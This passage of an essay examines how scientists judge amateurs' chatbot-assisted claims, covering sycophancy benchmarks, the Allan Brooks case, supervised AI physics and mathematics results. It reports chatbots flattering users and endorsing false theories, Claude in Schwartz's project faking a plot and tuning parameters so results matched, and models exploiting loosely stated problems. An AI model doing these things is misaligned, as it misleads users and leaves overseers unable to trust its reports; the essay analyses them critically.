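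We can't learn from either case how many claimants with correct results write to the wrong person, because people remember the amateurs who succeeded. Tiling is also unusually accessible to amateurs. Smith could see when two pieces of card overlapped, but someone with forty pages of quantum field theory from a chatbot has no check that simple.

### Judging a claim without reading it

Scientists were trying to sort out strangers' claims long before chatbots. *The Crackpot Index*, by the mathematical physicist John Baez (1998), is a joke scoring system for "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics". Everyone starts with minus five points, and a higher score is worse. A statement that is widely agreed to be false adds one point, and a logically inconsistent one adds three. Comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40, so an author could include 13 inconsistencies and still do better than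 someone who made the comparison once. The philosopher Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, said it warmed his heart that inconsistency added so few points compared with nearly everything else.

Most of Baez's items are about how the sender behaves. One that comes close to von Hippel's test gives an author ten points for mailing a theory to a stranger and asking them to keep it secret in case someone steals it. Von Hippel would be suspicious of the mailing itself, especially if the stranger works on something else. Chris Caldwell, in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, adapted the list for an online group about prime numbers and added deductions for signs of competence, such as five points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. A letter to the right specialist could earn a similar, though small, deduction.

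Aaronson wanted a way to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. He accepted that the author's name plays some part, but he worried about elitism and limited his ten signs to the text. Von Hippel instead sets the text aside and considers what the sender has done with it.

Aaronson's first sign is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard program for typesetting mathematics. He reckoned that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs showed this sign. To calculate a likelihood ratio, he would also need the share of correct breakthroughs that showed it. He mentions only two exceptions, the quantum computing researchers David Deutsch and Lov Grover, so he evidently thought that share was very small.

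Other signs concern whether the authors know the subject. They may misunderstand the question, ignore earlier work or spend pages explaining things that every specialist already knows. Von Hippel also wants to find out whether authors know the subject, but Aaronson has to open the paper to do it. One of Aaronson's commenters was sceptical of any such paper in pure mathematics that didn't thank an expert or two for reading a draft, which is even closer to von Hippel's test.

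A few of the signs can show that a result is wrong, which von Hippel's test can't do. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do. Afterwards he could reject papers that claimed to break the limit without reading them, because a paper that contradicts a theorem must contain a mistake. Similarly, an argument that one problem is hard must be wrong if it would work equally well for a problem that everyone knows is easy.

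Aaronson warned that a paper can fail some of his ten tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong. A result can also come from a trained mathematician, reach the right specialists and still be wrong. In June 2011, the German mathematician Gerhard Opfer announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) reported that within weeks the proof appeared to be unsound.

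Language models have made some of the older signs of a bad paper less useful. An amateur with a chatbot can produce a paper in TeX that spells Einstein correctly, avoids writing words in all capitals and cites plenty of earlier work. If wrong papers look as tidy as right ones, tidiness is little evidence either way. Von Hippel's test doesn't depend on how the paper looks, but an amateur can also ask a chatbot who works on the problem and write to that person without reading their papers. If many people do this, fewer bad results will go to von Hippel and more to specialists, and a letter to the right person will be weaker evidence that the sender knows the field.

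## How a person and a chatbot can settle on a false result

Someone who sends von Hippel a wrong result may have spent weeks on it and asked a chatbot many times whether it was right. In the October 4gravitons post, he warns that amateurs can convince themselves of nonsense, but he doesn't explain how. Sycophancy explains much of this, and researchers have measured how often chatbots go along with false claims in mathematics.

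### From a guess to a theory

In an invented example, a user wonders whether dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, could be an effect of time running slower at a galaxy's edge. The chatbot calls this an interesting idea and offers to develop it. It introduces a field for the rate of time, gives the field a symbol and writes an equation. Physicists use fields and equations of this kind, so the result looks like physics. The user can't tell whether the equation follows from the idea or whether the chatbot has only put the two side by side.

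The user asks whether the theory is any good, and the chatbot praises it. The user then asks for a prediction and gets a curve that resembles the measured speeds of stars. A specialist would ask whether the equation contains a number that the chatbot could adjust until the curve fitted, and whether the same field would disturb the orbits of the planets, which astronomers have measured very precisely. Someone who has never read a paper on dark matter may not think of either question. If they ask the chatbot to check the theory, it does so at the end of a long conversation full of agreement. The user builds on whatever it approves, and after a few rounds takes the original guess for granted.

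*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper about using language models in economic theory, describes the main way the models' mathematics fails as "fluent, plausible, and wrong". Such answers are less likely than garbled ones to put an amateur on guard.

Repeating the check helps less than it seems to. If a model misses 30% of serious errors in a calculation purely by chance, it will miss the same error three times in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But it may miss an error because it has learned something false, or because the user's wording steers it the same way every time. Then it will miss the error on the second and third checks too, and the chance of missing it all three times stays close to 30%.

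### Telling a model to make no mistakes

In May 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared a long prompt that he gives to AI models. Futurism reported that it began by calling the model a world-class expert in everything and told it never to hallucinate. Many people online made fun of him. Von Hippel was preparing for a Danish exam at the time, and he wrote in *Make No Mistakes* (4 gravitons, 2026) that his own mistakes in Danish had given him some sympathy for AI.

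Von Hippel explains chatbots in terms of stories. Developers adapt a language model until it almost always writes one half of a conversation with a fictional AI assistant. Current models also write a kind of monologue, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user's instruction is more text for the model to continue, unlike a setting in ordinary software. Adding "make no mistakes" makes the model more likely to write a story in which an assistant has received that order.

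Von Hippel expects a model's chain of thought to do some good, since the model may stop to ask what could have gone wrong and find a real problem. But when he and his classmates reread their written Danish, it helped less than it should have. Students who missed a wrong preposition the first time might miss it again, and too much checking led them to "correct" things that were already right.

A reader objected that ideas people see as close together may be far apart inside a model. Von Hippel agreed that this weakens intuitive accounts, including his own, of how a model will respond to a prompt. His comparison with the exam is better supported, because researchers have tested what happens when models check their own work.

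### Asking for proofs of false theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove false statements. They collected problems from 2025 high-school competitions and used GPT-5-mini to turn each one into a false but reasonable-looking statement. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and removed any that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false. One original problem, for example, was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

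This left 504 problems. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or went back to the original theorem, and failed if it offered a proof of the false statement. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, 70.2%. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95% of the time.

Most models failed more often on problems they couldn't solve. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. This puts amateurs with theories of quantum gravity at greater risk of having a false claim accepted, since they are asking about a problem that nobody has solved.

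The researchers also made the false theorem look like the model's own. They asked the model for a new theorem, secretly replaced its reply with one of their false ones, and then asked for a proof. Failure rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. A chatbot is in much the same position after a user has spent days developing a theory with it.

Some of von Hippel's readers believed that a good workflow would solve this. Petrov and colleagues tested simple versions of the idea on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the larger model wrote four answers and picked the best, its failure rate fell from 65.1% to 56.5%. When the smaller one repeatedly checked and revised its answer, its rate fell from 55.6% to 43.1%. Choosing answers by the models' stated confidence made little difference.

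Telling the models to make sure a problem was correct before trying to solve it did more, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate by 34.1 points. That is a larger effect than von Hippel's post would lead a reader to expect, although this instruction gave the model a definite task, while Andreessen's only told it not to err. Most of the improvement came from answers in which the model quietly repaired the statement and proved the repaired version. An amateur who skimmed such an answer could take it for a proof of the original claim. None of these methods brought the failure rate close to zero, so von Hippel is right to doubt that a workflow can be *immune*, but a careful workflow can still be much more reliable than a careless one.

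### Whether newer models do better

Two of the three researchers behind BrokenMath also worked on a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which they and their colleagues describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). It has 87 false statements based on the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. For example, the team might reverse the direction of an implication, or take a conjecture that a paper disproves and ask for a proof of it. These were the results in May:

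| Model | False statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% |

The best rate had therefore barely moved since BrokenMath, but the problems now came from current research instead of school competitions, so GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5. The drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is better evidence of progress, since both models faced the same statements. That progress is one company's, though. The other three models in the table went along with more than four in five false statements, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that this is dangerous when people who aren't experts use models for research. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.1, which carried out the nine-loop calculation, so they don't show how often it would have agreed with a reader's false theory.

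A model could do well on a test like this by distrusting everything, because every statement in it is false. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) measured this effect in *Euston*. They trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of statements drawn from research papers, one true and one false in each pair, and tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements that it hadn't seen. Before training, the model couldn't tell them apart. Afterwards it rejected 79% of the false statements, but it also rejected 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5%.

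An amateur would learn little from such a checker. Euston accepted about 48% of true statements and 21% of false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If a claim starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being right, Euston's approval raises that only to about 1 in 44. A much larger model should do better. GPT-5.5 hadn't simply started rejecting everything, since it also answered 74% of the genuine research questions in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

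Later results are mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It more often followed developers' instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. When answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The Decoder reported that on SOOHAK, another test of research mathematics, models confidently gave answers to problems that have no solution.

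All of these tests except Anthropic's are about mathematics, where researchers can make a true statement false by changing a word or two. The best-known physics tests consist of questions with known answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that leading models scored close to the maximum once experts had regraded their answers. A model that can answer such questions knows a lot of physics, but it may still not object when a user proposes bad physics.

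### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter for construction companies in Cobourg, Canada, spent most of May 2025 developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), it began on 6 May, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT about it that evening. When he remarked that mathematics took a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, the chatbot called this incredibly insightful. He then suggested that numbers might change over time. After only 36 messages, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil".

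Brooks had doubts from the start. He asked the chatbot whether he sounded delusional, and it told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. He sent screenshots to four old friends, and their enthusiasm encouraged him.

The theory, which ChatGPT named chronoarithmics, soon seemed to pass tests. The chatbot suggested trying it on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. It guided Brooks through setting up a Python program. The code took hours to run on his ageing laptop, and he had no idea what it was doing. ChatGPT then moved on to encryption and claimed that it and Brooks had broken the codes that protect banks and governments.

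Encouraged by the chatbot, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions on 15 May. He also messaged cryptographers across North America on LinkedIn. Two days later, one of them sent him puzzles to crack with his theory, then stopped replying. When ChatGPT later claimed to have decoded a radio signal from space, Brooks contacted dozens of researchers who look for alien life, including Jill Tarter, a former director of the SETI Institute.

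Von Hippel's test would have missed most of this. A chatbot helped Brooks send his cryptography to cryptographers and his alien signal to people who search for such signals, although he knew neither field.

According to Nolan (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral* reports that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Because these answers all came from the same model in the same conversation, together they were little more evidence than a single answer.

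He had also tried Google's chatbot, Gemini, while he still believed in the theory. It replied that he would be a modern Einstein if chronoarithmics worked, but did not say whether it did. The lack of replies from researchers shook his belief. He could understand why someone as eminent as Tarter might ignore him, but not why dozens of junior researchers would ignore a message from aliens. Michigan Public (2026) also reports that his doubts began when nobody answered.

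On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini. He realized that his earlier questions had been leading, so he described the theory as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of a real discovery was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied messages between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT replied that the discoveries were false.

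In Milton's account, Gemini based its answer on how often claims like this turn out to be right, much as von Hippel does with the letters he receives. It didn't find the first wrong step in chronoarithmics. Its answer was correct about Brooks, but an amateur with a real discovery might have gotten the same one. ChatGPT's confession wasn't much better evidence than its praise, because ChatGPT was again agreeing with what Brooks had come to believe.

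Brooks complained to OpenAI and later sued the company. A member of its support staff wrote to him that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which reportedly flattered its users less but still offered proofs of 29% of the false theorems in BrokenMath. Longreads (2025) cautioned that long conversations could still enter dangerous patterns. It cited Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, as saying that chatbots deep in a conversation can find it hard to recognize that they have wandered into absurd territory.

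In an April 2026 study reported by 404 Media, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using an invented user with signs of delusion. Some models were still considerably riskier than others.

Few people go as far as Brooks did. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. But people without these signs can also trust a false result because a chatbot gave it to them, and nobody has counted how many do.

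### What different checks can catch in physics

A new chat is the easiest check, and it removes the pages of agreement. It can expose an algebra mistake, an equation that adds a speed to an energy, or a symbol that changes its meaning halfway through. It is less likely to help if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if the user presents the doubtful part as a fact and asks only about what follows from it. A new chat may also draw on earlier ones. Shortly before Brooks began his conversation, OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to do this.

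A model from another company will probably make somewhat different mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not yet published. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) notes that many of the AI solutions to the first ten problems, in February 2026, were unsatisfying or defective. In a second round with ten new problems, the best system consulted a "council" of different models and used some of them to check its main model's work. It got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, got four or five. With only ten problems, the difference could be partly luck, and consulting several models also takes more computing power.

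Asking a second model may turn up a measurement that rules out a physics theory, often the quickest way to refute one. But models are trained on much the same books and papers, so they can repeat the same misconception. Brooks got opposite answers from Gemini by changing how he asked.

Persuasion has less effect on a numerical test. Suppose a chatbot works out how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. For small swings, the time depends only on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. Wider swings take longer, by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the angle, in radians, divided by 16. If the chatbot divides by 8 instead, its formula makes the time for a swing of 60 degrees to each side 13.7% longer than for a small swing. The correct formula gives 6.9%, and a short program that simulates the pendulum's motion step by step gives 7.3%. The chatbot's formula is therefore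 wrong, while the correct formula is an approximation, so its small difference from the program's result is expected.

At 5 degrees, however, the two formulas differ by less than 0.05%, so both would pass a rough test. The program must also start from the law of motion. If the chatbot builds its own formula into the program instead, the two will agree even if the formula is wrong, and a user like Brooks, who couldn't read his code, wouldn't notice. Even a good program only shows that the formula follows from the law. Someone still has to time a real pendulum to test the law itself, and many ideas about quantum gravity make no prediction that anyone can measure.

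Claude's checks on the nine-loop amplitude were mostly numerical too, but von Hippel thinks Anthropic happened to pick a problem whose answer was unusually easy to verify. He wants the company to consult a scientist before its next attempt, partly so that it has a plan for verifying the result. He doesn't object to unreliable methods in themselves. In *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, another 4 gravitons post, he writes that human intuition is also random and unreliable, but that people make up for this with tools, and that AI can in principle do the same.

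The strictest of these tools is a proof checker such as Lean. To use it, someone has to translate a result into a formal language, which Boldt calls laborious even with mathematicians' large library of existing definitions and proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* recommends this kind of check because a model can't pass it by persuading someone to agree. Lean would reject all the false proofs in BrokenMath if they were translated accurately.

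Lean's checker can't catch a dishonest or careless translation. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* describes the checker as "blind to meaning" and notes that models have exploited badly stated problems by solving trivial cases. Contradictory assumptions do even more damage. If one assumption in a theory implies that a particle has no mass and another implies that it has some, Lean will accept a valid proof of anything from the two together. A specialist might notice that the theory proves too much, but an amateur would see only that Lean had accepted the proof.

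Most amateurs' results wouldn't reach the stage where Lean could check them. When *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models for Lean proofs of 41 statements from recent mathematics papers, GPT-5.5 proved 17% of them, and a single proof could need thousands of lines of code. Newer models may well do better, but mathematicians have yet to make much of quantum field theory rigorous, even though physicists calculate with it successfully, so there is often no agreed formal statement for Lean to check.

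## Whether a strong model still needs an expert user

An amateur could answer von Hippel with his own example. Claude worked out the nine-loop amplitude from a short prompt with almost no scientific guidance, and anyone can pay to use the same model. By this argument, an amateur who typed the same prompt should have got the same formula.

Von Hippel gave this objection some support when he advised that AI can probably solve a problem that needs only other expertise or better programming skills. He also wrote on 4 gravitons that many people would be surprised to see "a reasonably affordable program" follow such a difficult recipe without much guidance. He was not surprised, because he had been watching what scientists did with these systems.

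The objection is right about the calculation, but an expert is also needed to choose a question worth answering and to recognize a wrong answer.

Claude did the nine-loop work and much of the checking, while physicists chose the question and confirmed the answer. But an amateur could also have used physicists' help, since the question was on a public blog and the published papers gave the method and Dixon's name. The amateur would probably have reached a correct result and known where to send it, so von Hippel's test wouldn't have counted against them.

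His advice about other people's skills also depends on choosing the right problem, because readers have to know a problem well enough to judge that a better programmer could solve it. That was a reasonable guess for the nine-loop amplitude, but not for quantum gravity, where the best physicists and programmers are stuck too.

### Schwartz's supervised paper

In *Vibe Physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes writing a paper on quantum field theory with Claude Opus 4.5. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he couldn't edit Claude's files. He also couldn't paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by other language models.

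The paper is about the spray of particles produced when electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a single number, the C-parameter, and predict how often each value should occur. Schwartz wanted to fix the predictions near one value, where the usual approximations break down and the results stop making sense. He picked a problem at the level of a second-year doctoral student because he was confident he could solve it himself and check every step.

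He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up plans and combine them into a list of 102 tasks for Claude to work through. After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references, which looked professional at first but not when he read it closely.

One plot showed the prediction with an uncertainty band, but Claude had left out one source of uncertainty that it judged too large, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Elsewhere it had changed parameters to make plots match and "verified" formulas using coefficients that weren't in the paper. The worst mistake was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed this at first, then needed hours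 to confirm that it was the problem.

Once Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong, it derived the missing piece and corrected the results. Claude also didn't know which standard tests to run for this kind of calculation, but when Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes. A student who had to learn the test might have taken two weeks. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms.

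The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. It went through more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution, with a new theorem and predictions experimenters can test.

Claude did nearly all of the work, but Schwartz chose the question and caught the most serious mistakes. An amateur could have typed any of his prompts, some of which were only a sentence or two long, but wouldn't have known which ones to type. They might well have stopped at the professional-looking draft. They would also have had trouble spotting the plot Claude faked, because the correct one in the final paper looks much like it.

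Opus 4.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. But three had grown stronger, including models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preferences, which is a particular danger for amateurs.

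The nine-loop calculation is evidence of progress, since Claude managed it without the kind of coaching Schwartz gave. It was also easier to check, because the answer consists of exact coefficients that can be compared directly when calculated in two ways. The width of an uncertainty band is partly a matter of judgement, and a wrong one is harder to spot.

With BootLoops, Schwartz later stopped choosing the problems himself and let Claude look for ones that suited it. Claude could find correct results this way, but Schwartz still needed specialists to steer it towards interesting ones. He is an expert in quantum field theory, but in ecology or population genetics he was in much the same position as von Hippel's readers were in physics.

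### Expertise among Claude Code users

Schwartz is one unusually skilled user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precise their instructions were, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

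The rating measures a user's expertise at the specific task, regardless of job title. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

On average, the users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, such as editing a file or running a command, compared with about five for a novice's prompt.

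Anthropic then looked at how the sessions ended. It counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence for this, such as code that passed its tests. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of problems along the way, such as errors or a frustrated user. The figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month:

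| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up with no code written after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and deep mastery adds little more. This fits von Hippel's argument, because he asks amateurs to read the technical literature, not to take a doctorate. The results also support his remark about programming skills. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, so knowing the problem mattered more than being a programmer.

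The evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user who has to keep accepting corrections may look like a novice partly because the session is going badly. Anthropic couldn't see what happened afterwards, and it counted a user's own confirmation as a sign of success, so a session could have scored well because an amateur was happy with a false theory. Most of the work was ordinary programming, where a test often fails if the code is wrong. Physics research seldom gives such quick feedback, so the gap between novices and others could well be wider there.

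### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

The best evidence for the amateurs comes from mathematics. Liam Price, the 23-year-old whose proof Tao confirmed, hadn't attended university. He and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, had been giving ChatGPT problems from a website that lists more than 1,000 of Erdős's questions. Price recalls in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that he entered problem 1196 on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing what it was or who had tried it.

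The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set, but 3, 5 and 6 don't, because 3 divides 6. Erdős gave each number *n* in such a set the weight 1/(*n* log *n*), using the natural logarithm, and added up the weights. The total for 4, 6 and 9 is about 0.32. The total for all the prime numbers is about 1.64, and Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a higher total.

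In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues guessed that, for sets containing only large numbers, the highest possible total falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. The best limit anyone had proved was about 1.4, also by Lichtman.

Price's prompt contained no mathematics beyond the problem itself. A reader copied it into pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet, described the task as a test of creative proofs and asked for a complete proof or disproof. That single prompt was enough, but Price said another problem on the list had needed more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours.

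*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, 2026) gives a cleaned-up version of the argument. It starts with a number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen prime or prime power until only 1 is left. For example, 12 can be divided by 2, 3 or 4. The chance of dividing by each power of a prime *p* is log *p* / log 12, which gives 28% for 2, 44% for 3 and 28% for 4. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

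Each number in the resulting chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain. The chances that a random chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The mathematicians choose the starting numbers so that the chance of passing through a large number *n* is roughly 1/(*n* log *n*), which is the weight Erdős gave it. So the weights can't add up to much more than 1 either.

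GPT-5.4 Pro's proof was much harder to follow. Lichtman told Scientific American that it was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Tao explained that the link to probability was only implicit. But the idea was new for this kind of problem. Previous researchers had all begun with the same standard steps, and Tao thinks they took a slightly wrong turn at the start. He and his co-authors have since used the idea to prove other results, including another conjecture from 1966.

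Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realized it was special and alerted specialists. Barreto also used software from Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, which accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* adds that Barreto expected to join OpenAI soon. That gave Barreto a reason to want the proof to be right, but it could not affect Lean's check.

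So the model supplied the main idea and did the work. Price's choice was little more than picking an item from a list somebody else had compiled, and other people recognized that the answer was right. Someone with a strong model therefore doesn't have to be an expert to get a correct and interesting result, but Price benefited from a precisely stated question, a friend who could read the answer and a computer that could check it.

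Hidden help probably doesn't explain the result either, because Price's prompt is public. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao has complained that nobody can tell how much mathematicians guide the AI systems that solve famous problems. It is harder to say how often an amateur could repeat Price's success. AI systems did poorly in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, but Bloom had chosen its problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. An amateur who tried the whole list might do better, although the easier problems might also interest fewer people. Many earlier AI solutions turned out to be less original than they first seemed, according to Scientific American.

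### An expert's theory of quantum gravity

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran has the training that von Hippel's correspondents lack. According to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), Chandrasekaran is a theoretical physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. Chandrasekaran's 83-page paper *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, which appeared on arXiv on 25 November 2026, proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory of gravity.

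Physicists often start with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it. In Einstein's theory, this eventually produces infinities that the usual methods can't remove. Chandrasekaran works instead with null cones, the surfaces that light rays trace out as they spread from a point or converge on one. Einstein's equations constrain the gravitational field on such a surface. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints first, then turns whatever is still free to vary into quantum quantities.

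The paper makes large claims. Chandrasekaran calculates how a pair of gravitons, the particles of gravity, can appear and disappear on a null cone, and gets a finite answer where the ripple method gives an infinite one. The theory also reproduces a correction to the entropy of black holes that the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by another method. This match is a useful test, but weaker than a prediction would be, because Sen's answer was already published. Chandrasekaran also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies.

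GPT-6 Astra helped with several of the calculations and proofs over many months. It used about 400 million tokens, 11 times as many as Schwartz's project, and OpenAI provided the computing power. Chandrasekaran thanks 15 physicists for discussions and comments on the draft, among them Juan Maldacena and Andrew Strominger, two leading theorists of quantum gravity. Their help doesn't mean they endorse the theory. But von Hippel's test would count slightly in the paper's favour, because an expert chose the question, shared the work with a strong model and consulted the right people.

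A day after the paper appeared, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a competing theory, rejected its main claim in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the calculation is sound, but he objects to how the paper gets from there to a quantum theory.

Some of them apply to any theory of this type. In quantum mechanics, unlike in classical physics, a particle's position times its momentum differs from its momentum times its position, so one classical formula can lead to several quantum theories. Chandrasekaran uses a standard rule to choose between them, but Oppenheim argues that nothing guarantees a theory built this way will reduce to Einstein's. He also expects the result to depend on how one solves the restrictions on the null cone. Physicists can instead impose the restrictions after the step to quantum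 theory, which may give a different answer, and Chandrasekaran doesn't check whether it does.

Oppenheim's more damaging charge is that the paper assumes things it needs to prove. The predictions of a theory of gravity shouldn't depend on how physicists label the points of spacetime, a requirement called diffeomorphism invariance. According to Oppenheim, Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom without showing that any quantum theory satisfies the axioms. Chandrasekaran does argue in an appendix that Einstein's theory, in the form used there, satisfies a set of axioms for quantum gravity, so the two physicists seem to disagree about how much that argument establishes.

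Oppenheim also says the paper doesn't explain a black hole's entropy by counting its possible internal states, as physicists want a quantum theory to do. It relies instead on an older mathematical shortcut and on a proof that a region of spacetime has only finitely many independent states. He objects that this proof assumes that a certain sum over the states is finite. He adds that the argument for recovering Einstein's equations needs a Hamiltonian, the quantity that determines how a quantum system changes over time, and that Chandrasekaran never constructs one.

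To find further problems, Oppenheim had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare them with the paper. They found 21 and concluded that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. This tally deserves less weight than his own objections, since he admits he didn't check every detail. But he knows the subject well enough to ask for the right list and notice large mistakes in it, which an amateur with the same agents could not do.

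Faisal reported on 28 November that physicists were split over the paper. Oppenheim has his own theory to defend and may be wrong on some points. Even so, months of work by an expert and a strong model had not produced a result that other experts felt they had to accept. This is partly due to the choice of question, because faster calculation doesn't remove the unwelcome choices that von Hippel sees in quantum gravity.

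### Why a computer can settle a theorem but not a theory

A theorem states only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, mathematicians can disagree only about the theorem's importance. Tao said it was too early to judge the long-term significance of Price's result, but he had no doubt that it was true.

Physicists also claim that their assumptions describe the world. For example, mathematicians can prove that under Newton's law of gravity, a single planet going round the sun follows the same ellipse for ever, and a computer could check the proof. But Mercury's ellipse slowly turns. Even after astronomers allow for the pull of the other planets, it turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. The proof is still correct, but the law is only an approximation, and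 physicists needed Einstein's theory to explain the difference.

Lean could help with part of the argument over Chandrasekaran's paper. It would accept the proof about finitely many states only if someone wrote down every assumption, including the finite sum that Oppenheim objects to. Everyone could then see that the proof depended on that sum, but they would still have to decide whether it was a reasonable assumption about gravity, and Oppenheim notes that physics has nothing like Lean.

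Physicists also need judgement to decide how well a theory fits the evidence. In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than Schwartz's, had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of them. In one paper, researchers wrote that their galaxy simulations matched observations. Claude classed this as an error because the match depended on combining different ways of calibrating the measurements.

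Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He had co-written a paper criticizing the same claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it. He also noticed that Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one has known uncertainties. A handful of cases is too few to tell how many of the 872 errors are real. But someone who didn't know how astronomers treat these calibrations would have had little reason to question Claude's correction.

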